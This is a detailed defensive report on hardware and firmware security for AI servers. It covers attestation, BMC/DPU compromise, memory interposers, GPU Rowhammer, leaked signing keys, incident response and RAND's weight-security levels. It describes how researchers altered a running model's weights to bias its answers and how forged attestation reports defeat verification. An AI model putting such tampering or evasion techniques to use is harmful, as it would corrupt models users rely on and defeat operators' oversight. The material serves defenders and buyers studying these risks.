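In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, demonstrated an attack of this kind on an AI model running on an NVIDIA computing platform. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's report, the attacker must already have access to the server's BMC or to its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and memory. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data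 in the server's memory.

Eclypsium's researchers used this access to change the model's weights remotely. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The researchers also manipulated its answers about health. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a similar change could lead a model to write insecure code.

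The usual check of a model file doesn't detect this, because the attacker changes the weights after the server has verified and loaded them. Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified file and the running model an "integrity gap" (quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, International Business Times, 2026). According to Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), traditional security controls could also miss the compromise. Those controls mostly run on the main operating system, and the DPU is a separate computer.

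The initial access an attacker needs is hard to get but realistic. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael showed how to bypass secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They used the bypass to install malicious software that loads before the DPU's operating system, then attacked the host server's memory from there. But an attacker may not need the DPU. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host itself, with its operating system and graphics drivers. A DPU or BMC is more useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden or survive a reinstallation.

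Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result. Its *AI Infrastructure* advertises a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA was also promoting a new security platform at the time of the demonstration. However, two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it against a real service.

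Confidential computing should block the most direct version of this attack by keeping the DPU out of the virtual machine's memory, if the customer has turned it on and checked the reports. Most server processors let operators without it restrict which areas of memory each device can reach. These operators can also send every server the same test questions and compare the answers. This could expose crude changes, but it would probably miss a bias on one topic if the questions were about others.

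### Monitoring servers in service

NVIDIA recommends keeping BMCs on a separate management network, installing updates promptly, and recording changes to firmware, settings and logins. The separate network is especially valuable because a BMC normally needs to communicate with only a few management machines. If a BMC contacts a storage server or an outside address, the operator should investigate.

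Network isolation doesn't stop attacks from inside the server. Moore shows that on many systems, software with full control of the host can create a BMC administrator account without a BMC password, so operators should look for new accounts as well as unusual traffic.

Relying on a BMC to report on its own firmware is risky. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, malware that had been running in the BMCs of some Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and could erase the servers' disks. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the installation and remained in place. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks wouldn't have removed it either, because a BMC keeps its firmware in separate flash memory. A separate root of trust that reads this memory directly gives better evidence, as does removing the flash chip and reading it with other equipment.

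### Cloud providers' own security controllers

The largest cloud providers have built their own hardware to limit how much they have to trust the BMC and the rest of the server.

Google's Titan chip guards the boot flash and keeps the server from starting until the chip has checked the first firmware. Each chip also has its own key, which Google uses to identify the machine. Google can then refuse credentials to a server that started the wrong software, even if the server is in the right rack.

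Microsoft's Cerberus chip also guards flash memory and blocks unauthorised changes to the firmware. Microsoft separately requires Azure servers to report how they started, and checks each report against a policy before letting the server handle customers' work.

AWS has gone further with Nitro, which moves networking, storage and management onto dedicated cards. A security chip on the motherboard controls access to the server's firmware. According to AWS, the chip also sits on the fast connection between the BMC and the main processor and can act as a firewall there. This addresses the route researchers have used to reach a server's memory from its BMC. AWS also says its staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server and read customers' data. NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine this claim, but a design review doesn't establish that every server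 follows the design.

Customers of all three companies mostly have to take these internal checks on trust. An AI lab that buys its own servers can inspect everything but can't buy a Nitro system, so it needs to ask server makers for a separate root of trust that covers the BMC. Government buyers can also ask for an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. Its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* includes a server's BMC in the evaluation if the BMC updates the platform's firmware.

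### Independent reviews of firmware

The BMC firmware that NVIDIA examined would have matched its reference value despite being vulnerable. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit, and that all customers can share one audit and its cost.

The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme applies this principle. A device manufacturer hires a reviewer from an approved list and gives it access to the source code. The reviewer publishes a short, signed report with hashes of the reviewed firmware and a summary of any vulnerabilities. The full findings can remain confidential, which makes manufacturers more willing to take part.

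A buyer can look up the firmware hash that a network card reports and see whether anyone has reviewed that version. An update changes the hash, and the old review doesn't cover the new version. If the update fixes a security flaw, the buyer has to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and fixed firmware that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined. Installing the fix is usually better, provided that the manufacturer commits to a prompt review of the changes.

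The manufacturer pays the reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest, although the approved list and published reports reduce it. Reviewers can also miss things. A S.A.F.E. review is still far better evidence than a supplier's own assurance, and a large buyer could require one before buying BMCs, network cards and drives as well as accelerators.

### Sorting the alerts from 1,000 servers

Suppose an AI lab receives 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and 0.5% of the 8,000 accelerators fail a check for harmless reasons. The lab gets 40 alerts. The causes below are invented.

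| Cause | Alerts | Evidence that would close them |
|---|---|---|
| The factory swapped the component lists of two servers | 16 | Each set of accelerators matches the other server's list exactly |
| The firmware is newer than the version on the list | 14 | The accelerator's manufacturer has signed a reference value for the newer version |
| The accelerator didn't answer | 7 | It passes every check after a technician reseats it |
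| The factory replaced an accelerator and didn't update the list | 3 | The accelerator's manufacturer confirms the new identity, and the server maker supplies a repair record from before shipping |

Staff should first repeat each check with a new nonce to rule out temporary faults, then group the remaining alerts by server, pallet and delivery date. If errors occurred independently across accelerators, the chance that any of the 1,000 servers had three or more would be less than 1%. Sixteen alerts in two servers therefore almost certainly have a common cause, which could be a swapped list or someone opening those two servers in transit.

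The last three alerts deserve the most time, although there are few. A thief who swapped an accelerator during shipping would cause the same alert as a factory repair. Staff shouldn't close such an alert just because someone at the server maker says on the phone that it was probably a repair. They need a record from before the shipment, and the accelerator's manufacturer should confirm that it sold that chip to that server maker.

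Suppose that one more accelerator has altered firmware. The lab now has 41 alerts, and a randomly chosen one has a 2.4% chance of being the real attack. Staff can't detect the attack from the total either, because harmless errors alone would often produce between 28 and 52 alerts. They can identify this accelerator only because its firmware hash matches no version the manufacturer has signed. Staff should keep the server isolated, preserve the firmware for investigation and recheck everything that travelled with the server.

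The lab shouldn't tolerate a mismatch rate of 0.5%, because an attacker could alter a few machines without exceeding it. It should instead reduce the false alarms, for example by making the supplier correct its lists before the next delivery. If the 40 harmless alerts affect 26 servers, the lab has to hold back 208 accelerators, worth about $6 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Checking 30 other components in every server would add 150 alerts at the same error rate.

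The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single faulty signal can lead operators to wrongly reject hardware worth millions, and that large training systems can tolerate almost no missing machines. Operators may therefore start dismissing alerts without investigating them, so a low false-alarm rate matters for security as well as cost.

### Repairs and returned parts

Acceptance checks continue after the first delivery. If 5% of the lab's 8,000 accelerators need replacing each year, 400 new or repaired ones will arrive annually, more than one a day. Each replacement gives someone a chance to introduce an altered part, and the work is often done under time pressure, with fewer witnesses than a large delivery.

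Before a part leaves, staff should record its serial number and identity, remove or erase any storage, and suspend its access to the fleet so that a stolen accelerator can't rejoin under its old identity. If the part handled especially valuable weights, the lab may prefer to destroy it and buy a new one.

A returned part should go through the same checks as a new one, starting with the seals and custody record. Repair companies often send back a different unit, so staff should neither treat a new device identity as an error nor approve it automatically. They should ask where the replacement came from and whether anyone has used it before. They should also confirm that the repairer has switched off any debugging access, which technicians may have needed to find the fault.

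The repaired server no longer matches its original platform certificate. The manufacturer can certify the change, or the lab can sign an updated component list. One person should fit the part and another should approve the new list, so that a single dishonest technician can't do both. If staff skip the update, the server will trigger an alert at every later check, and they will learn to ignore the alerts.

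A repair can also affect parts that nobody replaced. A technician fixing a fan could connect a laptop to the BMC and change its firmware. The lab should therefore recheck the whole server after any work that involves opening it or logging in to its BMC.

Cloud providers face a similar risk when they rent out whole servers without a virtual machine to confine the customer. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that its change to the BMC firmware of a rented IBM server remained after IBM reclaimed the machine. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware between customers. A provider that rents out accelerators this way should repeat the isolated start, the firmware checks and the reinstallation each time a server changes hands.

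## Attacks on attested hardware and how operators respond

A server can pass every acceptance check, produce valid attestation reports and still be under an attacker's control. Attestation assumes that nobody hostile can touch the server's memory, that software that started correctly stays unchanged, and that the chip's permanent code and secret keys are sound. Researchers broke each of these assumptions in 2025 and 2026, and a firmware update alone doesn't fully stop any of the attacks described here.

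### Physical access to the processor's memory

Confidential VMs keep their data encrypted in the server's main memory, which sits on removable modules. Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer fitted between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which reads memory traffic without altering it. It targets SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program rather than a whole VM, and works on servers with third-generation Intel Xeon processors and DDR4, an older type of memory. An attacker needs physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

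Battering RAM can also change protected data, because its interposer redirects memory addresses. KU Leuven, which developed the device with the University of Birmingham, says it costs less than €50 and needs only limited access to the motherboard. The attack defeats Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the same group, but this interposer behaves normally at first and turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch", as its inventors told The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could therefore fit one while a server is in transit, and software checks on arrival might miss it. The attacker would still need a way to activate it, and an inspector who looked under the memory modules should see it.

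In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the memory used in newer servers, with an attack called TEE.fail. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, again puts the equipment cost below $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. The researchers tested fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected.

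The attacker must also control the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but a dishonest cloud operator already does. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says it takes about 15.

On fully updated Intel machines, Chuang's group extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. They then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. On the AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential VM, despite a feature AMD added to hide encrypted memory from the operator.

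These attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and may be able to work out a secret from the pattern. SGX on personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger design to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

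### How a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU check

Customers rely on the CPU's report to show that the VM has checked the right GPU, and someone with a stolen CPU key can forge that report.

A dishonest operator can then run the customer's work on an unprotected machine. The operator obtains a valid report from a GPU in another server and falsely attests in a signed CPU report that the approved software has accepted that GPU. Both reports pass verification. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this without breaking the GPU or stealing its key. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running two applications with no TEE protection.

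A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel CPU would also accept reports signed with a key extracted from a server that the attacker bought and took apart at home. The operator therefore doesn't need to extract the key from the machine the customer is renting. Guards at the data centre can't prevent an attack on a server elsewhere, but a verifier that accepted only particular CPUs could reject the forged reports.

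Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the protection they promise. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It has said so since 2021, and it didn't issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends an integrity mode on newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks that redirect addresses. AMD plans no firmware updates for TEE.fail. Intel has told researchers that an update can't change its encryption engine, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes this year.

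The companies' position is consistent, but a common reason for buying confidential computing is to avoid trusting the operator, whose technicians are best placed to open the server. A TEE still helps against a hacker or an administrator working remotely, but customers can't count on it to stop a technician with an interposer.

The practical alternatives all involve identifying the machine and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only individual CPUs known to be in secure places. Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its TEEs. None of these methods detects an interposer, so somebody still has to control access to the building.

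### Memory changes after start-up

An accelerator's attestation report covers boot-time integrity, which means that the right software started. Runtime integrity means that the software and data stay unaltered while the machine is working, and three studies led by University of Toronto researchers show how an attacker can break it without touching the hardware.

Rowhammer attacks exploit a weakness in memory chips. Reading one row of memory cells very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows, which turns some of their 0s into 1s or the reverse. The attack doesn't change the firmware hashes recorded at start-up, so a new attestation report would look just like one made before the attack.

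| | GPUHammer (2025) | GPUBreach (2026) | GPUThor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Running programs on a GPU shared with the victim | Running an ordinary program on the GPU | Running an ordinary program on the GPU |
| Cards with bit flips | RTX A6000 | RTX A6000 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 |
| Error correction | Off | Off | Off on all four; also tested on the A6000 with it on |
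| Bit flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | 45 | About 73,000 to 378,000 |
| Most serious result | Ruined a model's accuracy | Took control of the whole server | Took control of the whole server with error correction on |
| NVIDIA's reply | Turn on error correction | It might update its security notice | Combine error correction with memory isolation and monitoring |

In *GPUHammer* (2025), flipping a single bit in an image-recognition model's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. NVIDIA responded by recommending error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. ECC slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers were renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

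GPUBreach flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory each program may use. This let an ordinary program read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. The researchers also changed one instruction in an NVIDIA mathematics library, which reduced models' accuracy to zero without changing their weights, so rechecking the weights' hash would not detect the attack.

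The researchers then used the GPU to take over the host computer, even though the host's IOMMU, which restricts the areas of host memory a device can reach, was on. Google paid them a $600 reward.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then caused so many bit flips that ECC failed. On an A6000 with ECC on, it produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. In one other case, three bits flipped in the same block, and ECC made a wrong correction without raising an alarm.

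The researchers could take over the host with either a detected or a silent error. After a detected error, the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack only if the host's IOMMU was off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. Following NVIDIA's advice to use both protections would therefore have blocked attacks that used detected errors, the more common kind, but not those that used silent ones. The researchers tested only four of the card's roughly 380 memory banks, so a patient attacker would probably find more silent errors. Preparing the attack took them about four days.

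GPUThor can also put a card out of service. The attack caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, the server loses about five and a half hours a day.

### What the tests say about data-centre accelerators

All the vulnerable cards use GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation GPUs. Leading data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of the three studies flipped a bit in it. GPUHammer tested an A100 with HBM2e, and GPUThor tested an A30 with HBM2. GPUThor also flipped no bits on several newer cards without HBM, including the L4 and L40.

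These results are encouraging but don't prove that HBM is safe. The researchers developed their methods on GDDR6, and HBM may have different defences that need different methods. In 2023 Ataberk Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a laboratory test board, so stacked memory isn't inherently immune. The A100's memory also has ECC on the memory die, which could hide single flips from a tester.

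H100s and the first Blackwell accelerators also have on-die ECC, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says it turns on automatically in Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. On-die ECC makes a Rowhammer attack harder, but several bit flips in one block could still defeat it. No public test appears to have settled whether such an attack works on the HBM3 and HBM3e memory in these accelerators.

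NVIDIA's confidential computing system gives each GPU to a single VM, so another customer can't run an attack on the same GPU. *GPUHammer* leaves open whether other Rowhammer attacks would work in this mode, such as one launched by a malicious program in the customer's own VM.

Operators need runtime monitoring to detect these attacks. In its August 2026 guidance, summarised by the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), NVIDIA recommends watching for ECC errors, unexpected GPU resets and "row remapping", in which the GPU replaces a damaged row of memory with a spare. It recommends data-centre products for higher assurance.

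Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and that silent errors don't trigger row remapping. Their attack also made the A6000 report itself as defective within 18 hours. An operator who treats this as an ordinary fault and returns the card for replacement may lose the best evidence of an attack.

### Flaws in permanent code

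No update can remove a flaw in a chip's permanent start-up code. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, demonstrated the consequences on an EPYC 7413 from AMD's Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. Their attack uses only software, but the attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to change the firmware in its flash memory, which a cloud operator has and a hijacked BMC could provide. They did not report the attack's cost.

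AMD designed SEV-SNP to recover from flawed firmware. The processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, and newer firmware gets a value from earlier in the chain than older firmware does. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't calculate the newer version's key. But Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which is enough to calculate every key in the chain, so they could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

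Requiring a minimum firmware version therefore doesn't stop the attack, because the forger can claim to meet it. The forger could also vouch for a GPU in another machine, as with TEE.fail.

AMD published a security brief on the first part of the attack in May 2026. It told Shen and Qin that an internal expert saw no need to act on the second part, because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The second part does depend on that flaw, but this isn't very reassuring, because the flaw is permanent and Milan can't reject the old firmware that contains it. Later EPYC generations have an extra check that blocks the first part of the attack, and Shen and Qin didn't show that the whole attack works on them.

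A Milan processor's history therefore matters, because someone who had it before delivery could have copied the root secret and passed the processor on with its valid identity intact. Shen and Qin also warn that an attacker could plant code in the firmware of Milan servers whose owners don't use SEV-SNP. AMD advises reinstalling official firmware in that case, which should remove the planted code but can't make a copied secret safe again.

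### Stolen signing keys

An attacker doesn't have to break a chip if its manufacturer loses control of a signing key. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to sign malware. The certificates were for Windows software, not GPU firmware. In 2023 another group leaked keys from the motherboard maker MSI, including some for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks the first firmware a computer runs. The hash of the matching public key is burned into fuses, so MSI couldn't simply move the computers it had already sold to a new key.

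How much damage a theft does depends on what the key signs.

| Stolen secret | What the thief can do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Forge that chip's reports | Reject the key; a firmware update may create a new one if the root secret is safe |
| One chip's root secret | Forge its reports for any firmware version | Reject the chip's identity and replace the chip |
| Firmware-signing key | Make many chips accept altered firmware | Retire the key, if the chips have a spare |
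| Key that signs reference values | Make a verifier accept altered firmware | Revoke its certificate and sign the correct values with a new key |
| Key that certifies chips | Give any computer a valid identity | Revoke its certificate and issue new ones to all the genuine chips |

Attestation can still expose firmware signed with a stolen key, unless the thief also has the key that signs the reference values. Manufacturers should therefore store the two keys separately, under the control of different people.

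### Containing and repairing a failure

Suppose a technician replacing a fan finds an interposer under a memory module in an Intel server used for confidential computing. Staff last inspected the module 90 days ago. The operator should respond in this order:

1. **Isolate the server.** Staff cut off its network access and suspend its credentials. They preserve the device and the logs for investigators, and inspect other servers that came in the same delivery or that the same people handled.
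2. **Revoke its identity.** The operator removes the CPU from its list of accepted machines and tells customers to reject it too.
3. **Rotate its keys.** The operator and its customers replace every password and key that the server could have read in the past 90 days.
4. **Replace the CPU.** The old one's attestation key may be in someone else's hands, so its reports are no longer evidence of anything.
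5. **Attest again.** After reinstalling the firmware and software, staff register the new CPU and check fresh reports from a separate machine before returning the server to service.

The operator shouldn't wait for Intel to revoke the CPU's certificate, because Intel considers the attack out of scope. Chuang's group succeeded against a system that had Intel's highest trust rating.

Operators have to complete revocation before issuing new keys, or the attacker could use a forged report to obtain those too. A new encryption key also can't protect decrypted model weights that the attacker has already copied, only the remaining copies.

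Other failures need different repairs:

| Failure | Would a new attestation report reveal it? | Would a firmware update repair it? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware with a known flaw | Yes, if the verifier sets a minimum version | Usually | Update, raise the minimum and attest again |
| Altered firmware signed with a stolen key | Yes, if its hash matches no reference value | Only if the chip can also retire the key | Isolate the machine and reinstall approved firmware |
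| Bit flips in GPU memory | No | No | Reset the GPU, rebuild the host's software, turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and stop sharing the card |
| Interposer on the CPU's memory | No | No | Remove it, reject and replace the CPU, and rotate keys |
| Root secret exposed by permanent code | No | No | Replace the chip |

GPUBreach and GPUThor can both take over the host, so operators should rebuild it after a GPU memory attack. Resetting only the GPU would not remove anything the attacker had installed on the host.

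Replacement is hardest when a flaw affects a whole product generation. A provider with thousands of Milan servers can't replace them quickly, but it can stop accepting their attestation reports as grounds for releasing secrets. It could still use the servers for work that doesn't depend on attestation, after reinstalling the firmware and restricting who can change it. Operators should keep some spare capacity, or they will be tempted to leave doubtful machines in service.

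### Seals, sensors and enclosures that erase secrets

Physical protections either leave evidence of an intrusion or react to it. They cover different parts of a server, so a well-protected chip can sit next to unprotected memory.

| Protection | What it can detect | Effect on a memory interposer | Where buyers can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal | Someone opening a crate or server | May show that someone had access | The factory or buyer can add one to any server |
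| Sensors in the chip | Abnormal voltage, clock speed, temperature or light | None | Payment cards, security chips and some FPGAs |
| Backside protection | Attacks through the back of the silicon | None | AMD chips; the reported example is Versal Gen 2 |
| Enclosure that erases secrets | Someone opening, cutting or drilling into it | Can erase the keys first, if the memory is inside | Specialised cryptographic modules, such as some IBM cards |

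Seals are cheap but least useful against a dishonest operator, whose staff have legitimate reasons to open servers and can apply new seals afterwards. A customer could reduce this problem by controlling the supply of seals and sending its own inspector to witness repairs.

Sensors defend the chip itself by detecting attacks, and the chip can respond by restarting or erasing its keys. A voltage sensor, for example, is meant to catch attacks like the one Robert Buhren and colleagues demonstrated in 2021, which extracted secrets from AMD processors by briefly disturbing their supply voltage. But an interposer that only monitors memory traffic needn't disturb the voltage or anything else the chip measures.

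Attackers with laboratory equipment may target a chip's circuits from the back because wiring covers the front. Manufacturers usually mount high-performance chips face down, which makes the back easier to reach, and infrared light can pass through thinned silicon to the circuits.

In November 2026, AMD announced hardware to protect against such attacks. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) says AMD is building the protection into the silicon, and pictures a Versal Gen 2, a chip that combines programmable logic with processors. AMD doesn't appear to have announced the protection for its Instinct AI accelerators or EPYC processors. Buyers should ask AMD exactly which products have it.

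Enclosures that erase secrets offer the strongest protection of the four. A typical design surrounds the circuits with a mesh of fine wires, and cutting or moving a wire makes the module erase its keys. A battery keeps this protection working while the module is unplugged.

An AI server would be hard to protect in the same way. Eight H100s can give off more than five kilowatts of heat, which the enclosure would have to let out without leaving a gap for a probe. Technicians also couldn't replace a failed memory module without triggering the erasure, and rough handling in transit might trigger it too. No mainstream GPU server appears to have such an enclosure.

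An operator could keep its most important keys in a small protected module and release them to servers only when needed. The module wouldn't protect a key after its release, so the operator would still need locked server rooms, cameras and a rule that nobody opens a server alone.

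## What attestation changes in whom clouds, defence users and AI labs must trust

A company that rents an accelerator without attestation has to trust everyone who can alter the machine, from the chip's designer to the technicians at the data centre. Attestation lets the company check some of their work remotely. But the checks depend on certificates, signatures and reference values, and for a GPU nearly all of these come from its designer.

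The table shows the effect on a customer who checks the reports of both the main processor and the accelerator.

| Party | Risks that fall | Risks that remain | New dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | None | A Trojan or a flaw in the design | Its root key decides which chips count as genuine |
| Foundry | Unauthorised extra chips, if someone else loads the keys | Altered circuits | None, unless it also loads the keys |
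| Provisioning site | None | Wrong fuse settings, such as debugging left open | It could copy secrets or obtain certificates for fake chips |
| Server maker | Altered accelerator firmware and counterfeit accelerators | Added components, and altered parts that nobody measures | The accuracy of its component lists |
| Cloud operator | Remote access to customers' data, and altered software at start-up | Physical attacks, and shutting the machine down | It passes on the reports and can withhold them |
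| Verifier | None, since there was no verifier before | None | Wrong verdicts, outages, and records of who uses which chips |
| Firmware signer | Withdrawn versions running unnoticed | A back door in signed firmware | Its reference values and revocations decide which machines pass |

NVIDIA has four of these roles for its own GPUs. It designs them, certifies their identities, signs their firmware and, for customers who use its remote service, checks their reports. A dishonest NVIDIA could plant a back door with or without attestation, so attestation hardly changes customers' exposure to deliberate misconduct. It does make them more exposed to theft from NVIDIA and to NVIDIA's mistakes. A stolen certification key was of little use when nobody checked certificates, but a thief could now use one to pass off an unprotected computer as a GPU, and customers might send it their secrets.

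The value of this exchange depends on whom the customer fears most. A start-up worried about its cloud provider gains a lot, but a Chinese ministry worried about NVIDIA or the US government gains almost nothing.

### Clouds: running the fleet and convincing customers

A cloud provider can use attestation to control its own machines. It already possesses them and can run its own verifier, so it doesn't need to convince anyone else. Attestation mainly lets it rely less on freight companies, repairers and its own technicians, because a server with altered firmware fails a check before it receives any customer's work. The same system can also track location. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its TPUs across its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which cites Reuters.

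It is harder for a provider to prove something to customers, because the provider is one of the parties they want to check. Customers need the signed attestation reports themselves, not just the provider's summary, and a verifier that the provider doesn't control.

If the provider's staff can't read a customer's virtual machine, they can't easily debug it or notice that the customer is using it to attack someone. Providers and customers are also likely to disagree about revocation. For example, if NVIDIA puts a certificate on hold, a cautious customer might stop using 500 rented GPUs that the provider considers safe. The contract should specify who pays for the time those GPUs sit unused.

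Apple's Private Cloud Compute requires customers to trust the operator less than most services do. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log, a public list that it can add to but can't remove entries from without being noticed. An iPhone sends data only to a server whose software is on the list. Apple could still publish malicious software, but outsiders would have a chance to find it, and Apple couldn't secretly give one targeted person a different version. A log like this doesn't let outsiders inspect closed GPU firmware, because they can't read the code from its hash.

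### Defence: isolated sites and the power to switch systems off

A classified site usually belongs to the government that uses it, so hiding data from the machine's owner matters less than it does in a commercial cloud. Its users worry more about altered equipment, dishonest insiders and dependence on a company they can't reach in a crisis.

Since the site has no internet connection, staff have to bring in the manufacturer's reference values and revocation data, for example through a one-way link. A site that copies the whole set of data also doesn't have to query the manufacturer about individual GPUs, so the manufacturer can't count them.

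On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a policy on military and intelligence uses of AI that formally addresses dependence on vendors. The policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

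The sentence's condition about knowledge and approval could apply to all of these actions or only to modifying a system. On the second, stricter reading, a vendor must not be able to disable a system even with approval. The memorandum's definition of the "AI technology stack" includes chips, servers and accelerators, but the rule refers to an "AI system", and the text doesn't make clear whether that includes accelerators. Including them makes sense, since the system can't run without them.

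An accelerator maker has several ways to interfere with a fielded system, even if its chips contain no hidden switch:

- It could revoke a certificate or reference value that the site's verifier follows automatically.
- It could end the licence for an online verification service.
- It could release a faulty or malicious firmware update.
- It could stop supplying security fixes and spare parts, which would degrade the system slowly.

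A contract clause gives the government a remedy against a vendor that does these things, but the vendor can still do them. Technical measures do more to limit what the vendor can do. The government can run the verifier, test each update before installing it, and choose chips that require the owner's signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's, as Caliptra does. But it can't make its own security fixes for closed firmware, so it still depends on the vendor for them, whatever the contract requires.

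The government also shouldn't ignore every revocation, because the manufacturer may have found a real compromise. A sensible policy would distinguish between giving a machine new secrets and letting it finish its work. A revocation could immediately stop the release of further keys, while an air-defence system already in operation would keep running until an officer decided to stop it.

The memorandum requires agency heads to order an end to contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, for review before any publication. The law firm Crowell expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. If they do, accelerator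 buyers should ask that the requirements explicitly cover revocation and firmware updates.

### AI labs: protecting model weights

The Defense Department's Levels of Assurance are an awkward fit for AI labs because they focus on system failure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, addresses theft directly and proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

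| Level | Attackers it should stop | Illustrative size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
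| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels correspond only roughly to the military ones, because RAND describes whole operations against a lab and the NSA grades individual attacks. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years, within the limit of about six for an LoA1 attack. The SL4 operation takes 100 person-years, twice the limit for LoA2. A lab aiming for SL4 therefore has to consider some attacks that the military guides reserve for LoA3.

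RAND recommends confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running. This reduces how much a lab must trust its cloud provider, but it isn't enough even for SL3. The attackers at that level include insiders, and an insider with access to the server room could afford the memory interposers that researchers have built for less than $1,000. At SL5 the attacker might also recruit someone at the foundry or steal the manufacturer's keys, and an attestation report can't reveal either.

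For SL5, the highest security level, RAND suggests isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and new hardware that would store a model's weights and let users run the model but not read the weights. Banks already keep their most important keys in devices that work this way, but nobody has built one that can run a frontier model. RAND also expects labs to need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

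The SL5 Task Force, formed to work out how labs could reach SL5, published its first recommendations in late 2025. It treats the supply chain as one of five areas, along with networks, machines, buildings and staff. Its case for starting early is that secure data centres and new hardware take years to build, so a lab that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. This argument is especially persuasive for accelerators, because a lab can't add a better root of trust to a chip it has already bought.

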